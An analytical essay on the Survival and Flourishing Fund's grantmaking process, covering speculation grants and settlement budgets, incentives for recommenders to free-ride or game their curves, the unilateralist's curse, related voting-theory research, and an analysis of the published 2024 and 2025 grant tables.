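If Tallinn puts back exactly what speculators spent, B equals G, and a grant has to match the average to break even. If he puts back twice as much, a grant needs only half the average. A speculator's budget depends on how their grants compare with other speculators' grants, so the budgets don't all grow just because every speculator had an excellent year.

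The table below adds two more invented speculators, Ben and Carla, to SFF's example. The three have spent $200,000 in total, and the last three columns show how each speculator's budget changes under three possible settlement budgets.

| Speculator | Grant | Value per dollar | Tallinn puts back $200,000 | Tallinn puts back $225,000 | Tallinn puts back $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $50,000 | 0.66 | +$38,000 | +$49,000 | +$82,000 |
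| Ben | $100,000 | 0.30 | −$20,000 | −$10,000 | +$20,000 |
| Carla | $50,000 | 0.24 | −$18,000 | −$14,000 | −$2,000 |
| *Value needed to break even* | | | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.25 |

The middle settlement budget gives SFF's factor of 3. Ben's grant is equally good in all three cases, but he loses $20,000 of his budget in the first and gains $20,000 in the last. Recommenders' valuations determine each speculator's share of the settlement budget, and Tallinn decides its size. However good the grants were, the programme could not have grown from $4 million to $20 million unless Tallinn was willing to put in more money.

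SFF describes all this as its default practice and says it may change the rules considerably if problems appear. It also lets speculators fund things the round is unlikely to value, as long as they accept that their budgets will probably shrink.

### The 2026 round and the block on advocacy groups

Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, according to the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp. He gave the figure in a reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by a recommender in that year's round. Speculation Grants to applicants in the 2025 table totaled $7.67 million. That table omits anyone who got a Speculation Grant but no recommendation, so the full 2025 figure may be higher.

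The round also grew from about 120 proposals to about 200. Almost every proposal needs a Speculation Grant to enter, so the speculators' approvals must account for most of the increase. A single speculator can approve a proposal, but all the recommenders then have to skim it.

Habryka told Chen that in the same round SFF "just blocked all speculation grants to all advocacy organizations" after about 25 of them had more or less been told to expect the money. He guessed that the block had delayed $5–6 million, with a possible range of $3–10 million, and he knew of one grant of $500,000. He said these groups had been relying on Speculation Grants because the main round is so slow.

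Even at the middle of his range, the delayed grants made up about two thirds of the $8 million if that total included them, or about two fifths of what speculators had tried to give if it did not.

Habryka isn't neutral, since he was planning a rival platform and his organisation applies to SFF for money. But *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender, supports the basic claim. It describes "confusing policies on applicant eligibility", including an attempt to avoid funding many advocacy projects. According to the recommender, the policies wasted evaluation time and left applicants uncertain, which suggests that they affected the main round as well as the early grants.

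SFF's public position on funding advocacy is unclear. The restriction has a precedent, since Aaronson told readers in 2022 that SFF's charity rule excluded political advocacy groups. But in 2025 speculators gave $285,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI policy. SFF also invited applications for "policy advocacy" in the climate change round and "legislative advocacy" in the animal welfare round in its 2026 announcement.

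The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp answered many of the post's criticisms but did not mention advocacy. Another recommender commented that SFF had suggested they wait to write about their main concern until SFF settled a final policy in September. The recommender did not say what the concern was. SFF's 2026 recommendations are now out, but it does not appear to have published a final policy on advocacy.

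Habryka also objects to a recent rule that, by his account, permanently bars applicants for anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke in which a fictional character makes one. A single speculator can approve a grant despite every other speculator's doubts, but SFF can still bar applicants under such rules or exclude a whole category of them partway through a round. An advocacy group without a Speculation Grant can then enter the main round only through whitelisting, if SFF allows it. Habryka told Chen that the block finally pushed him to build Lightcone Commons, which has since decided its first round of grants.

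## What the rules reward in theory

A recommender can fund an applicant that nobody else likes, because the formula gives no weight to the others' doubts. Curves can't go below zero, so a colleague who finds the applicant uninteresting and one who thinks it will do serious damage both enter zero, with the same effect. They can only try to change the supporter's mind before the curves lock.

Agreement among recommenders also counts for little. If three recommenders each think a charity could use at most $1 million, the limit is still $1 million, the same as with one supporter. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that something has gone wrong when this happens, in *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, his account of the second round of 2021.

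### Leaving a shared favourite to someone else

Because every grant to an applicant lowers the value all recommenders place on giving it more, a recommender can gain by letting a colleague go first. Suppose two recommenders, Dana and Eli, direct $100,000 each. Both value an applicant S, and each also has a personal favourite that the other values at zero. Each recommender values the first dollar at 10 if it goes to S and at 8 if it goes to their own favourite. For each applicant, the value of a further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000.

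The table compares the results when both people draw their true curves with the results when one or both pretend that S is worthless. The last two columns show how much each person values the result according to their true curves, with the honest result set at 100.

| | S | Dana's favourite | Eli's favourite | Worth to Dana | Worth to Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $86,000 | $57,000 | $57,000 | 100 | 100 |
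| Only Dana pretends | $67,000 | $100,000 | $33,000 | 108 | 75 |
| Both pretend | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 56 | 56 |

Dana gains because Eli fills part of the gap. Once Eli is paying for both S and his own favourite, each dollar Dana withholds from S lowers S's grant by only about 44 cents, and Eli's favourite loses the other 56 cents. But if Eli withholds too, both do much worse, and Dana would have been better off paying for S herself. The tactic therefore suits only someone confident that a colleague will fund what they withhold.

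In this example, Dana can produce the same grants without entering a suspicious zero by marking the first dollar to S at 6 instead of 10.

*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies a similar move in voting. A voter pretends to oppose an option that will win anyway, and a rule that tries to satisfy everyone then gives that voter more weight on other issues. Of the rules it examines, only the one that maximises total satisfaction is immune. The paper also finds that the move can backfire when a group decides issues one after another, and that voters need to know everyone's preferences to tell whether it will. Recommenders are better informed than these voters because the app shows them a simulated result while they can still change their curves, though their colleagues can change theirs too.

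Habryka's answer to this kind of gaming is that the funder decides last. In the example, Tallinn could undo Dana's tactic exactly by cutting her share to about $57,000 and giving the rest to Eli. He would have to cut her share further to leave her worse off than if she had been honest.

But Tallinn would first have to know that Dana was pretending. A recommender who sincerely rates S at 6 draws the same curve as Dana, and would lose 43% of their budget for an honest opinion. Tallinn can read the recommenders' notes to tell the two apart, but a clever recommender who is pretending can write plausible notes.

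Recommenders also want to be invited back. Mowshowitz expected that anyone who went "sufficiently rogue" would lose much of their allocation and any future invitation. This discourages gaming, but it also puts pressure on sincere recommenders with odd favourites, who know that the money is Tallinn's and that he can cut their budgets before it goes out. The formula lets them ignore everyone else's taste, but one way to protect themselves is to value a strange applicant somewhat lower than they believe it deserves.

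### Room for more money

Under the straight-line formula b(1 − L/a), doubling the amount an applicant can use (b) always doubles its grant. The benefit of a higher first-dollar value (a) depends on L, the value of a dollar when the budget runs out, which is higher when money is scarcer. Raising a from 5 to 10 lifts the grant from 90% to only 95% of b when L is 0.5, but from 20% to 60% when L is 4.

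Money was plentiful in 2021, and Mowshowitz advised applicants to ask for a lot and to have a credible case for spending it. He imagines a charity that can use $200,000 and has no plans beyond that. If a recommender ends its curve at $200,000, with a at 10 and L at 2.5, the charity gets $150,000. If the charity tells some story about what it would do with another $200,000 and the recommender ends the curve at $400,000, it gets $300,000, twice what the more accurate request would bring.

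Two cases from that round fit the pattern. Mowshowitz regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, and blamed the app's default curves and the group's reasonable request. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on feeding people after a nuclear war, benefited from the opposite effect. Recommenders disagreed about how much money it could use, and it received the largest amount any of them estimated, because a recommender with a lower estimate stops giving sooner but cannot stop the others.

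An organisation that saves its grant money may also find it harder to argue for more next time, so it has a reason to expand even if it would work better by staying small.

Recommenders can now draw their curves freely, and money is scarcer than it was then. Both changes should weaken the distortion, but recommenders can still start from the applicant's own figure.

### When the most optimistic person decides

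The same freedom is more worrying when a grant could do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning people who can each take an action alone. Each estimates its value with some error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value V is negative, the chance that at least one of N people acts anyway is

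1 − F(−V)^N

where F(−V) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make the action look good. The most optimistic estimate decides, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that someone's estimate is far too high.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly approving the project. The chance that at least one person approves it rises to about 50% with four people and 87% with the S-process's twelve.

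These figures overstate the danger at SFF, partly because recommenders talk to one another, which can correct mistakes before the money goes out. Recommenders also have limited budgets, so an applicant has to beat their other options, not just be slightly better than nothing. If an estimate had to exceed 1 instead of 0, the chance that at least one of twelve people funds the project would fall from 87% to 24%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a higher bar like this to anyone who knows that others could also act. A tight budget raises the bar automatically, so the curse should be worst in rounds with plenty of money, like those of 2021.

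A milder version of this problem affects harmless projects. The highest of twelve such estimates is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the truth, so an applicant with one passionate supporter will often be worse than the supporter thinks.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, deferring to existing institutions or holding a majority vote. They acknowledge the objection that much progress came from mavericks whose peers would have voted them down. They reply that people may remember the successes better, but accept that a bias towards acting alone can be useful where other forces hold people back too much. SFF could argue that grantmaking is such a field, since many panels already favour safe applicants. This argument is good for projects whose worst outcome is wasted money, but much weaker for projects that could hurt people, because other funders' caution would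 not offset the damage.

Giving every recommender a veto would create the opposite problem. If a project's true value is +1, the chance that at least one of twelve people wrongly thinks it is harmful is again 87%.

#### The veto of 2021 and the asterisks that followed

In the second round of 2021, each recommender initially had a veto that could keep a grant off SFF's public list, although the applicant would still get the money. The recommenders unanimously gave up the veto. Mowshowitz explains that other people would have read an unused veto as approval, so he would have felt obliged to use his against AIObjectives@Foresight, the only funded applicant whose work he considered actively harmful. Giving up the veto let SFF publish a complete list without any recommender having to vouch for every grant.

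There was still a more extreme option, which he calls the ultimatum. He believes someone would have used it if one particular organisation had been about to receive money, but he was unsure whether it would have worked.

SFF has since let recommenders object in public. The *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* already marks controversial grants that some recommenders wished to disown. In later lists, one asterisk means that one recommender publicly disendorsed the grant, and two mean that at least two did. The Charter Cities Institute's $119,000 recommendation in 2024 has two asterisks. Two of the 88 entries in the 2025 list are marked: Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, with $667,000 and two asterisks, and Zig Zag Technology, with $30,000 and one.

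The asterisks don't reduce the grants. They are also a poor measure of disagreement, because recommenders may not want to criticise an applicant in public, and the lists can't show objections that persuaded a recommender to withdraw their support.

Ovelle Bio also shows a weakness of averaging. The Synthetic Mean Recommender contributed $108,000 to it, although at least two recommenders disowned the grant. Values can't go below zero, so a recommender who strongly opposes a grant lowers the average no more than one who is indifferent to it.

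### Counting objections and shared favourites

Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see. Each colleague would decide how much weight to give an objection, and would distinguish between being persuaded by it and deferring to someone they still disagreed with. This would make warnings harder to miss while leaving the final choice with the recommender who supported the grant.

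Putting the negative numbers into the formula would be riskier. An objector could enter −1,000 and effectively veto everyone else's support. SFF would also have to decide how one person's −5 compares with another's +5, a problem the S-process avoids by keeping the lists separate.

His other main proposal was to pay for shared choices first. An applicant that most recommenders would fund if they each controlled the whole budget would get its money before they divided the rest. In the earlier example, either Dana or Eli would give S about $111,000 if they alone controlled the full $200,000. If S gets that sum first and they split the remainder, each favourite gets about $44,000. Judged by their true curves, both are about 5% better off than if they had spent separately and honestly.

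In a larger group, funding shared choices first would also remove most of the reward for pretending. One person who left S off their list could not stop the majority from funding it, so they would free very little money for a personal favourite. But grants to personal favourites would shrink by more than a fifth. The change would make the process more honest by giving more weight to consensus. The Synthetic Mean Recommender already shifts weight toward consensus.

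### Donors who coordinate their gifts

Mowshowitz also tried to find a formula that would take account of how many people support a grant, and reports that every version created terrible incentives. Research on dividing budgets suggests why this is hard. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, start from an earlier theorem about voters who simply approve or disapprove of each candidate for funding. It proves that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

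- No voter can ever gain by lying.
- No other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- Every voter sees some money go to a candidate they approve.

Aziz and colleagues therefore ask how much a voter can gain by lying. Under the Nash product rule, which chooses the division with the highest product of all voters' utilities, lying can at most double a voter's utility. This limit also holds when voters report that further money is worth less and less, as recommenders do. Under some other rules, the possible gain grows with the number of voters. In their simulations of the Nash rule, at least one voter could almost always gain by lying, but never by much.

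SFF's separate spending gives up efficiency instead, most clearly when the value of each extra dollar doesn't fall as an organisation receives more. Suppose Dana and Eli each value every dollar to their own favourite at 10 and every dollar to S at 9. Neither can gain by lying, because neither can change the other's choices. Each spends $100,000 on their own favourite, which they value at 1 million. If both had given their $100,000 to S instead, each would have valued the result at 1.8 million.

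Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, look for divisions in which no group would rather pool its own share of the money and spend it differently. Dana and Eli's spending on their favourites fails this test. The Nash product rule passes when charities can absorb unlimited money, but can fail when they have limited room for funding. Lindahl equilibrium passes even with these limits. It works like a market in which each donor faces personal prices for supporting each charity, and Kroer and Peters found an efficient way to compute it. Because SFF's applicants have limited room for funding, Lindahl equilibrium would be a more natural alternative to the S-process than the Nash rule.

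*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) avoids the theorem by assuming that each donor mainly wants to help whichever of their chosen charities has the least money. In its example, one donor has $900 for charities A, B and C, and another has $100 for C and D. The paper's rule gives A, B and C $300 each and D $100. Under this rule, no donor or group of donors can gain by lying.

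If the donors' curves were the same for every charity they support, the S-process would match this result when it drew money from the donors in a steady nine-to-one ratio. If it instead alternated between them dollar by dollar, C and D would look equally needy at first, and the second donor would split the $100 between them. The first donor's remaining money would then go to A, B and C, leaving D with $50. The software never takes a dollar back, so the order in which the funder's curves release money can change the grants even when each recommender's total stays the same.

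### Predicting the next panel

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that speculators can best increase their budgets by making grants that the next round will value highly. That round usually comes long before anyone can tell whether a project has worked, so speculators gain by predicting the panel's opinion.

Suppose a speculator can spend $50,000 on either of two applicants, and settlement pays $3 per unit of value, as in SFF's example. The panel will certainly rate the safe applicant at 0.5 of the round's best dollar. The unusual applicant has a 20% chance of convincing the panel that its work is worth five times as much as anything else in the round. Otherwise, the panel will rate it at 0.05.

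The safe grant adds $25,000 to the speculator's budget. Because SFF caps values at 1, the unusual grant adds $100,000 if it succeeds completely and removes $42,500 if it fails. On average, it loses $14,000, whereas it would gain $106,000 if values could go up to 5. Under the actual cap, it would need about a 47% chance of winning over the panel to match the safe grant.

An outstanding grant could still gain indirectly if it set the top of the scale and lowered the ratings of all the others, because they would then take a smaller share of the settlement budget. Recommenders would have to give it a value many times higher than the rest. Mowshowitz says that in 2021 nobody entered values that differed by orders of magnitude, though he thought their real estimates of impact should have differed that much.

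SFF explicitly allows speculators to choose the unusual applicant and accept a smaller budget, and someone who cares more about the project than about future influence may well do so. But speculators who do this often will have less to spend in later years than those who match the panels' taste.

The panel also changes from year to year, and speculators approve grants without knowing who will be on it, so they can't simply cater to one recommender's interests. Whether this uncertainty favours safe choices depends on how settlement combines the recommenders' opinions.

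Each of twelve recommenders independently has a 10% chance of rating another unusual applicant at 1, and otherwise rates it at 0. The chance that at least one of them rates it at 1 is 72%, but its expected average rating is only 0.1. The table shows the expected change in the speculator's budget from a $50,000 grant, again at $3 per unit of value.

| | Strongest rating counts | Average rating counts |
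|---|---|---|
| Safe applicant, which everyone rates at 0.5 | +$25,000 | +$25,000 |
| Unusual applicant | +$58,000 | −$35,000 |

If the strongest rating counts, a speculator can do well by finding applicants that one person on a varied panel will love. If the average counts, the speculator should look for applicants that most of the panel will like, even though an applicant needs only one supporter in the main round.

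The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives no formula for combining the ratings. In its example, it values the first dollars "recommended for the Beta Institute", the grantee. One recommender's curve directs each of those dollars in the ordinary simulation, so settlement probably uses that recommender's valuation.

Tallinn's own curves also enter the calculation. If the simulator multiplies a recommender's rating by the value Tallinn places on that recommender's judgement, speculators also have to guess which recommenders he will trust. A speculator could then lose money on an applicant that only Tallinn's least trusted recommender rates highly.

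## What the published grant tables show

The rules let one recommender fund an applicant alone, and the published tables give some idea of how often this happens. The 2024 and 2025 rounds are the easiest to compare because they were the first two with separate tracks and a Synthetic Mean Recommender, and Tallinn was the only donor in both.

Each row of the tables covers one application that received a recommendation, so an organisation with two successful projects has two rows. Four columns divide the money between the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The columns don't identify individual recommenders, and an entry can come from one to six people under Main, or one to three under Freedom or Fairness. In the counts below, a row draws on a column if its entry there is above zero, even if it is only $1,000.

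### Who directed the money

The table compares what each group directed with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimates before the round, in millions of dollars.

| | Recommenders | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
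| Synthetic Mean Recommender | Simulated | – | 1.69 | – | 3.58 |
| Total | | 5–15 | 19.01 | 10–20 | 34.33 |

The three Freedom recommenders directed 41% of the money in 2025, up from 17% the year before. The amount was three and a half times the top of the estimate. Mowshowitz and the AI ethicist Nell Watson served on the Freedom Track in both years, so a change of recommenders probably doesn't explain the increase. The amount a recommender directs depends mostly on the funder's curves, which suggests that Tallinn chose to send far more through this track. The Fairness recommenders directed less money than in 2024, although the whole round grew by 81%.

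A track's name is a poor guide to what its members funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also totals the 2025 money by the flags that applicants chose. Applications flagged for freedom, with or without fairness, received $11.82 million from all four columns together. The Freedom recommenders supplied $13.99 million in total, so at least $2.17 million of their money went to applications without the freedom flag. Applications flagged for fairness received $14.31 million. At most $1.80 million of that came from the Fairness recommenders, so at least 87% came from outside the Fairness Track.

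The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which represents the group's average opinion, directed 9% of the money in 2024 and 10% in 2025. That was about 1.2 times as much as the average human recommender directed in 2024, and 1.4 times as much in 2025.

### How often one group supplied the money

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the table | 80 | 88 |
| Rows with nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender | 37 | 57 |
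| Money in those rows | $6.49 million (34%) | $16.77 million (49%) |
| Rows that draw on only one column | 39 | 30 |
| Money in those rows | $6.63 million (35%) | $4.52 million (13%) |
| Rows with at least 90% from the Freedom Track alone or the Fairness Track alone | 24 | 31 |
| Money in those rows | $3.16 million (17%) | $8.51 million (25%) |

In 2025, nearly half the money went to applicants that received nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. They included four of the eight applicants with recommendations above $1 million. This fits SFF's statement that its list does not represent the group's average opinion.

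The 30 rows that draw on a single column are limited evidence of conviction. Ten draw only on Main, where up to six recommenders may have agreed. Another 17 draw only on Freedom and three only on Fairness, so at most three of the twelve recommenders directed money to each of those 20 applicants. Together the 20 received $2.33 million, or 7% of the round. Single-column grants also tend to be small, with a median of about $100,000, compared with about $240,000 for the whole table.

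But counting only these rows misses grants that came almost entirely from one track. When a group has more money to direct, it works further down its list and adds small sums to applicants that others chose. For example, the Main Track contributed $12,000 to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, while the Freedom Track contributed $1 million. Such additions may be why rows with a single column became rarer in 2025 as the budget grew. The last two lines of the table allow for them. By that measure, the share of money that depended almost entirely on a three-person track rose from a sixth to a quarter.

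A similar amount, $9.57 million or 28% of the round, went to applicants with broader support. In their 20 rows of the 2025 table, the Main and Freedom Tracks each supplied at least a quarter of the recommendation. These applicants include the AI Policy Institute, with $1.64 million, and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, with $1.13 million.

The AI Policy Institute and Palisade had narrower backing in 2024, when the institute's $142,000 came entirely from the Freedom Track and Palisade's $586,000 entirely from the Main Track. An applicant favoured by one group of recommenders can later gain support from other groups, though some of the recommenders had also changed.

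### MIRI, FAR AI and GovAI

The 2025 recommendations for three organizations show how differently large grants can come about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for a halt to the development of AI more capable than humans, FAR AI does technical safety research, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies AI policy.

| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
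|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

MIRI received 97% of its money from a track with three members. This may reflect conviction, but recusals are another likely reason for its low figure under Main. Two of the six Main recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI, and the recusal rules would normally stop them from directing money to it. Recusals may also have affected the average, depending on whether the software counts a recused recommender as a zero or leaves that person out. SFF doesn't say which it does.

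The grants to FAR AI and GovAI seem to reflect consensus. Together with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, they received 42% of the money allocated through the Synthetic Mean Recommender. GovAI got nothing from the Main Track, even though Main Track recommenders drew half the curves averaged in the Synthetic Mean. Some of them probably valued GovAI but spent their own budgets on applicants they valued more. If so, GovAI was a widely liked second choice, which recommenders tend to miss when they spend separately.

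Matching pledges complicate this reading. FAR AI and GovAI both chose a matching rate of 0.25, which raises an applicant's curves the most. FAR AI got 74% of its recommendation from the Synthetic Mean Recommender in 2025, compared with only 10% in 2024, before matching existed. But the rate can't be the whole explanation, because the Effective Institutions Project chose the same rate and got nothing from this recommender, while Tarbell chose a rate of 1 and got $402,000 from it.

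An applicant that the average recommender valued can still have a zero in this column. It may have fallen just below the cut-off, or a human recommender may have given it so much money that the next dollar lost most of its value.

Changes between 2024 and 2025 suggest that this happens. Nine applicants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 table got at least half their money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, and four of them reappear in the 2025 table.

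| | 2024 total | From the Synthetic Mean | 2025 total | From the Synthetic Mean | From Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems | $64,000 | $52,000 | $706,000 | $0 | $689,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $29,000 | $516,000 | $0 | $504,000 |
| SaferAI | $95,000 | $72,000 | $311,000 | $0 | $307,000 |
| The Future Society | $97,000 | $97,000 | $336,000 | $0 | $336,000 |

All four became Freedom Track grants and grew several times over. The Freedom recommenders probably had enough money in 2025 to fund them well past the point where the average curves would have added more, since the average opinion of all four is unlikely to have collapsed in a year. If so, some grants that seem to reflect only one track's conviction went to applicants that many recommenders liked.

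### Small early grants as nominations

In 2025, 82 of the 88 rows include a Speculation Grant. These grants total $7.67 million, with a median of $40,000. In 2024, 71 of the 80 rows include one, for a total of $4.83 million and a median of $20,000.

Many of these grants are too small to matter much as funding. Of the 71 in 2024, 40 were for exactly $10,000 or $20,000. Longview Philanthropy received $10,000 early and then a recommendation for $522,000. In 2025, 43 applicants received $40,000 or less from speculators, $1.10 million in all, and the round later recommended $10.62 million for them. One of them, SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received $20,000 early and then a recommendation for $754,000.

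Since a Speculation Grant of any size guarantees the applicant a place in the round, a speculator who wants recommenders to consider an applicant can spend $10,000 and keep the rest of the budget for others. The round-number grants and the large recommendations that followed suggest that many speculators do this. Some small grants may also have met small, urgent needs, and the tables don't record how much early money an applicant requested.

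Other Speculation Grants were clearly meant as funding. In 2025, fifteen grants of $200,000 or more made up 56% of the early money. The largest grant in either year was $1.12 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024. That is almost three times the $400,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund cited as a typical speculator's budget a few months later, so either one speculator had an unusually large budget or several contributed.

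#### What speculators passed over in 2024

Eight of the nine applicants without a Speculation Grant in 2024, including university groups at Brown, Berkeley and Vanderbilt, received a total of $1.87 million from the Fairness Track. This was 83% of the track's money. No speculator had admitted these applicants, so the Fairness recommenders presumably had to whitelist them.

Speculators' preferences can therefore keep out a whole type of applicant unless recommenders seek it out. In 2025 the pattern disappeared, and only $5,000 of the Fairness Track's money went to an applicant without a Speculation Grant. By then at least two of the track's three recommenders, Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár, were also speculators. The tables can't show whether speculators had become more open to fairness projects or the Fairness recommenders had stopped searching beyond the admitted list. For 2026, the Survival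 and Flourishing Fund asks speculators to consider the goals of the tracks and theme rounds.

### When the early grant was larger than the recommendation

In each year, seven listed applicants had a Speculation Grant larger than the round's recommendation.

| Year | Applicant | Speculation Grant | Recommendation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab, Australian National University | $480,000 | $32,000 | $448,000 |
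| 2024 | Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $260,000 | $53,000 | $207,000 |
| 2024 | Effective Institutions Project | $210,000 | $145,000 | $65,000 |
| 2024 | Palladium Magazine | $100,000 | $42,000 | $58,000 |
| 2024 | Technology Strategy Roleplay | $49,256 | $9,000 | $40,256 |
| 2024 | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $170,000 | $154,000 | $16,000 |
| 2024 | AI Safety Info | $60,000 | $47,000 | $13,000 |
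| 2025 | Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| 2025 | Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $144,911 |
| 2025 | Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| 2025 | Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| 2025 | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 2025 | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
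| 2025 | James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |

The differences total $847,256 in 2024 and $589,911 in 2025, or about 4% and under 2% of the money SFF expected to distribute in those years. They are the only sums in the tables that speculators gave against the round's judgement.

In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported $2.51 million in grants beyond the recommendations. About $0.78 million of that was Tallinn's separate grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the remaining $1.73 million or so came from speculators. The speculators' amount has fallen in each round since, even though total early grants rose between 2024 and 2025.

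Speculators approved $495,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute across 2024 and 2025, while the two rounds recommended $138,000. The 2024 recommendation came entirely from the Freedom Track and the 2025 one entirely from the Main Track, so the institute had at least one supporter on each panel, but neither panel recommended as much as speculators had approved. Whoever approved the second grant did so after a panel had recommended only about a fifth of the first, which suggests they believed strongly in the institute.

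A recommendation below the early grant doesn't always mean that the speculator misjudged the applicant. The recommendation for James Payor was only $8,000 less than the early grant. The Center for AI Safety received an early grant of $50,000 in 2024 and then a recommendation for $1.15 million, but a year later the panel recommended less than speculators had given. A speculator who used the first panel's recommendation to predict the second's would have given too much.

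### People who both admit and recommend

The public list of speculators from February 2025 includes 18 of about 40 speculators. Four of the six named recommenders in the 2024 round are on it: Mowshowitz, Solaiman, Watson and Deger Turan, who runs Metaculus. Five of the nine named in the 2025 round are also on it: Mowshowitz, Solaiman, Watson, Gyevnár and Soares. Across both rounds, the list includes six of the twelve different recommenders SFF named.

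The real overlap between speculators and recommenders could be larger, because more than half of the speculators are anonymous, as were six recommenders in 2024 and three in 2025. The overlap is greatest in the two small tracks, Freedom and Fairness. In 2025, both named Freedom recommenders and two of the three Fairness recommenders were speculators, compared with one of the four named Main recommenders.

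In 2025, 20 applicants received money only through the Freedom or Fairness Track, and 18 of them had a Speculation Grant. In some cases, the same person may have admitted the applicant and then directed all its money, so the funding would rest on one person's judgment. In others, a speculator and up to three recommenders may have reached the same view separately. SFF doesn't publish which speculator approved which grant, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

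### The applicants that are missing

About 120 proposals entered the 2025 round and the table lists 88 recommendations, so roughly three quarters of the applicants that entered were recommended for some money. Speculators therefore had a great deal of say over who received anything, and recommenders mainly decided how much. Recommendations ranged from $15,950 to $2.04 million, and the eight largest made up a third of the total.

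The table omits the other 30 or so applicants and those that speculators never admitted. It would include an applicant that one recommender loved but might leave out one that eight recommenders mildly liked. Without a list of rejected applicants, nobody outside SFF can check how often applicants with broad but moderate support failed to get a grant. SFF's simulation of a larger 2025 budget helps a little, because it identifies a few applicants that fell just below the cut-off.

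The missing rows also make speculators look more accurate than they were. If an applicant received $40,000 early and the round recommended nothing, the whole $40,000 would exceed the recommendation. But in both years, the differences for the seven listed applicants add up to the total SFF published. SFF's total therefore seems to leave out early grants to applicants the round later turned down. Nearly all of the 30 or so missing applicants in 2025 must have had such a grant. If these grants were typically $40,000, like those in the table, the true amount beyond the recommendations would be about $1.8 million instead of $0.59 million.

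Nor can the tables show whether MIRI's grant, which depended on three people, did more good than FAR AI's, which followed the average.

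## What recommenders, speculators and applicants report

The grant tables show which groups funded an applicant but not why. The only evidence of their reasons comes from a handful of participants who have written or talked about the process. Many recommenders and more than half of the speculators are anonymous, and people with strong opinions about the process are more likely to publish them. Several who have given accounts also have a stake. Habryka runs a rival platform and applies to SFF for money, Mowshowitz agreed to evaluate that platform's grants for a fee, and Chen is an applicant. Their accounts can show how particular decisions were made and which complaints recur, but not how common an experience was or whether the grants did any good.

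Speculators have published less than recommenders or applicants. Aaronson's 2022 posts are still the fullest account from a speculator, and he clearly chose mathematics and science teaching out of conviction.

### Cooperation and reputation in 2021

Mowshowitz's long account of the second round of 2021 describes a round with six recommenders and $9.6 million. The group met four times, for several hours each. Between meetings, they read applications, did their own research and talked to applicants. Tallinn had picked the six partly at random and partly for a variety of perspectives.

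The variety had limits, and separate curves protect unusual opinions only if some recommenders hold them. Mowshowitz is a critic of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. He thought most of his colleagues reasoned in its terms, and only one other recommender shared many of his concerns. By his count, more than half the money went to organisations that used the movement's name or branding in their application titles.

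Mowshowitz reports that everyone tried to draw honest curves, although they had plenty of chances to game the result. In 2026 he still credited SFF with an unusually strong norm against gaming and with shutting out people who try it.

This cooperation also moved some decisions toward consensus. Recommenders took it seriously when a colleague thought an applicant was harmful. Colleagues raised this objection to several applicants that someone had first wanted to fund, and many of those applicants received no money. The published tables can't show these reversals, so they make the recommenders look more independent than they were.

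Discussion also weakened objections. Mowshowitz first thought that Ought, a non-profit building research tools on the language model GPT-3, was doing net harm, because its tools would speed up routine papers more than original thinking. Several colleagues were positive about it, which he suspected was partly because they knew the people involved. He came to expect some net benefit and stopped trying to talk others out of funding it, though he remained confused about the project and never wanted to fund it himself. In another case, a question he asked at a meeting led a colleague to give the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund much more than Mowshowitz thought wise.

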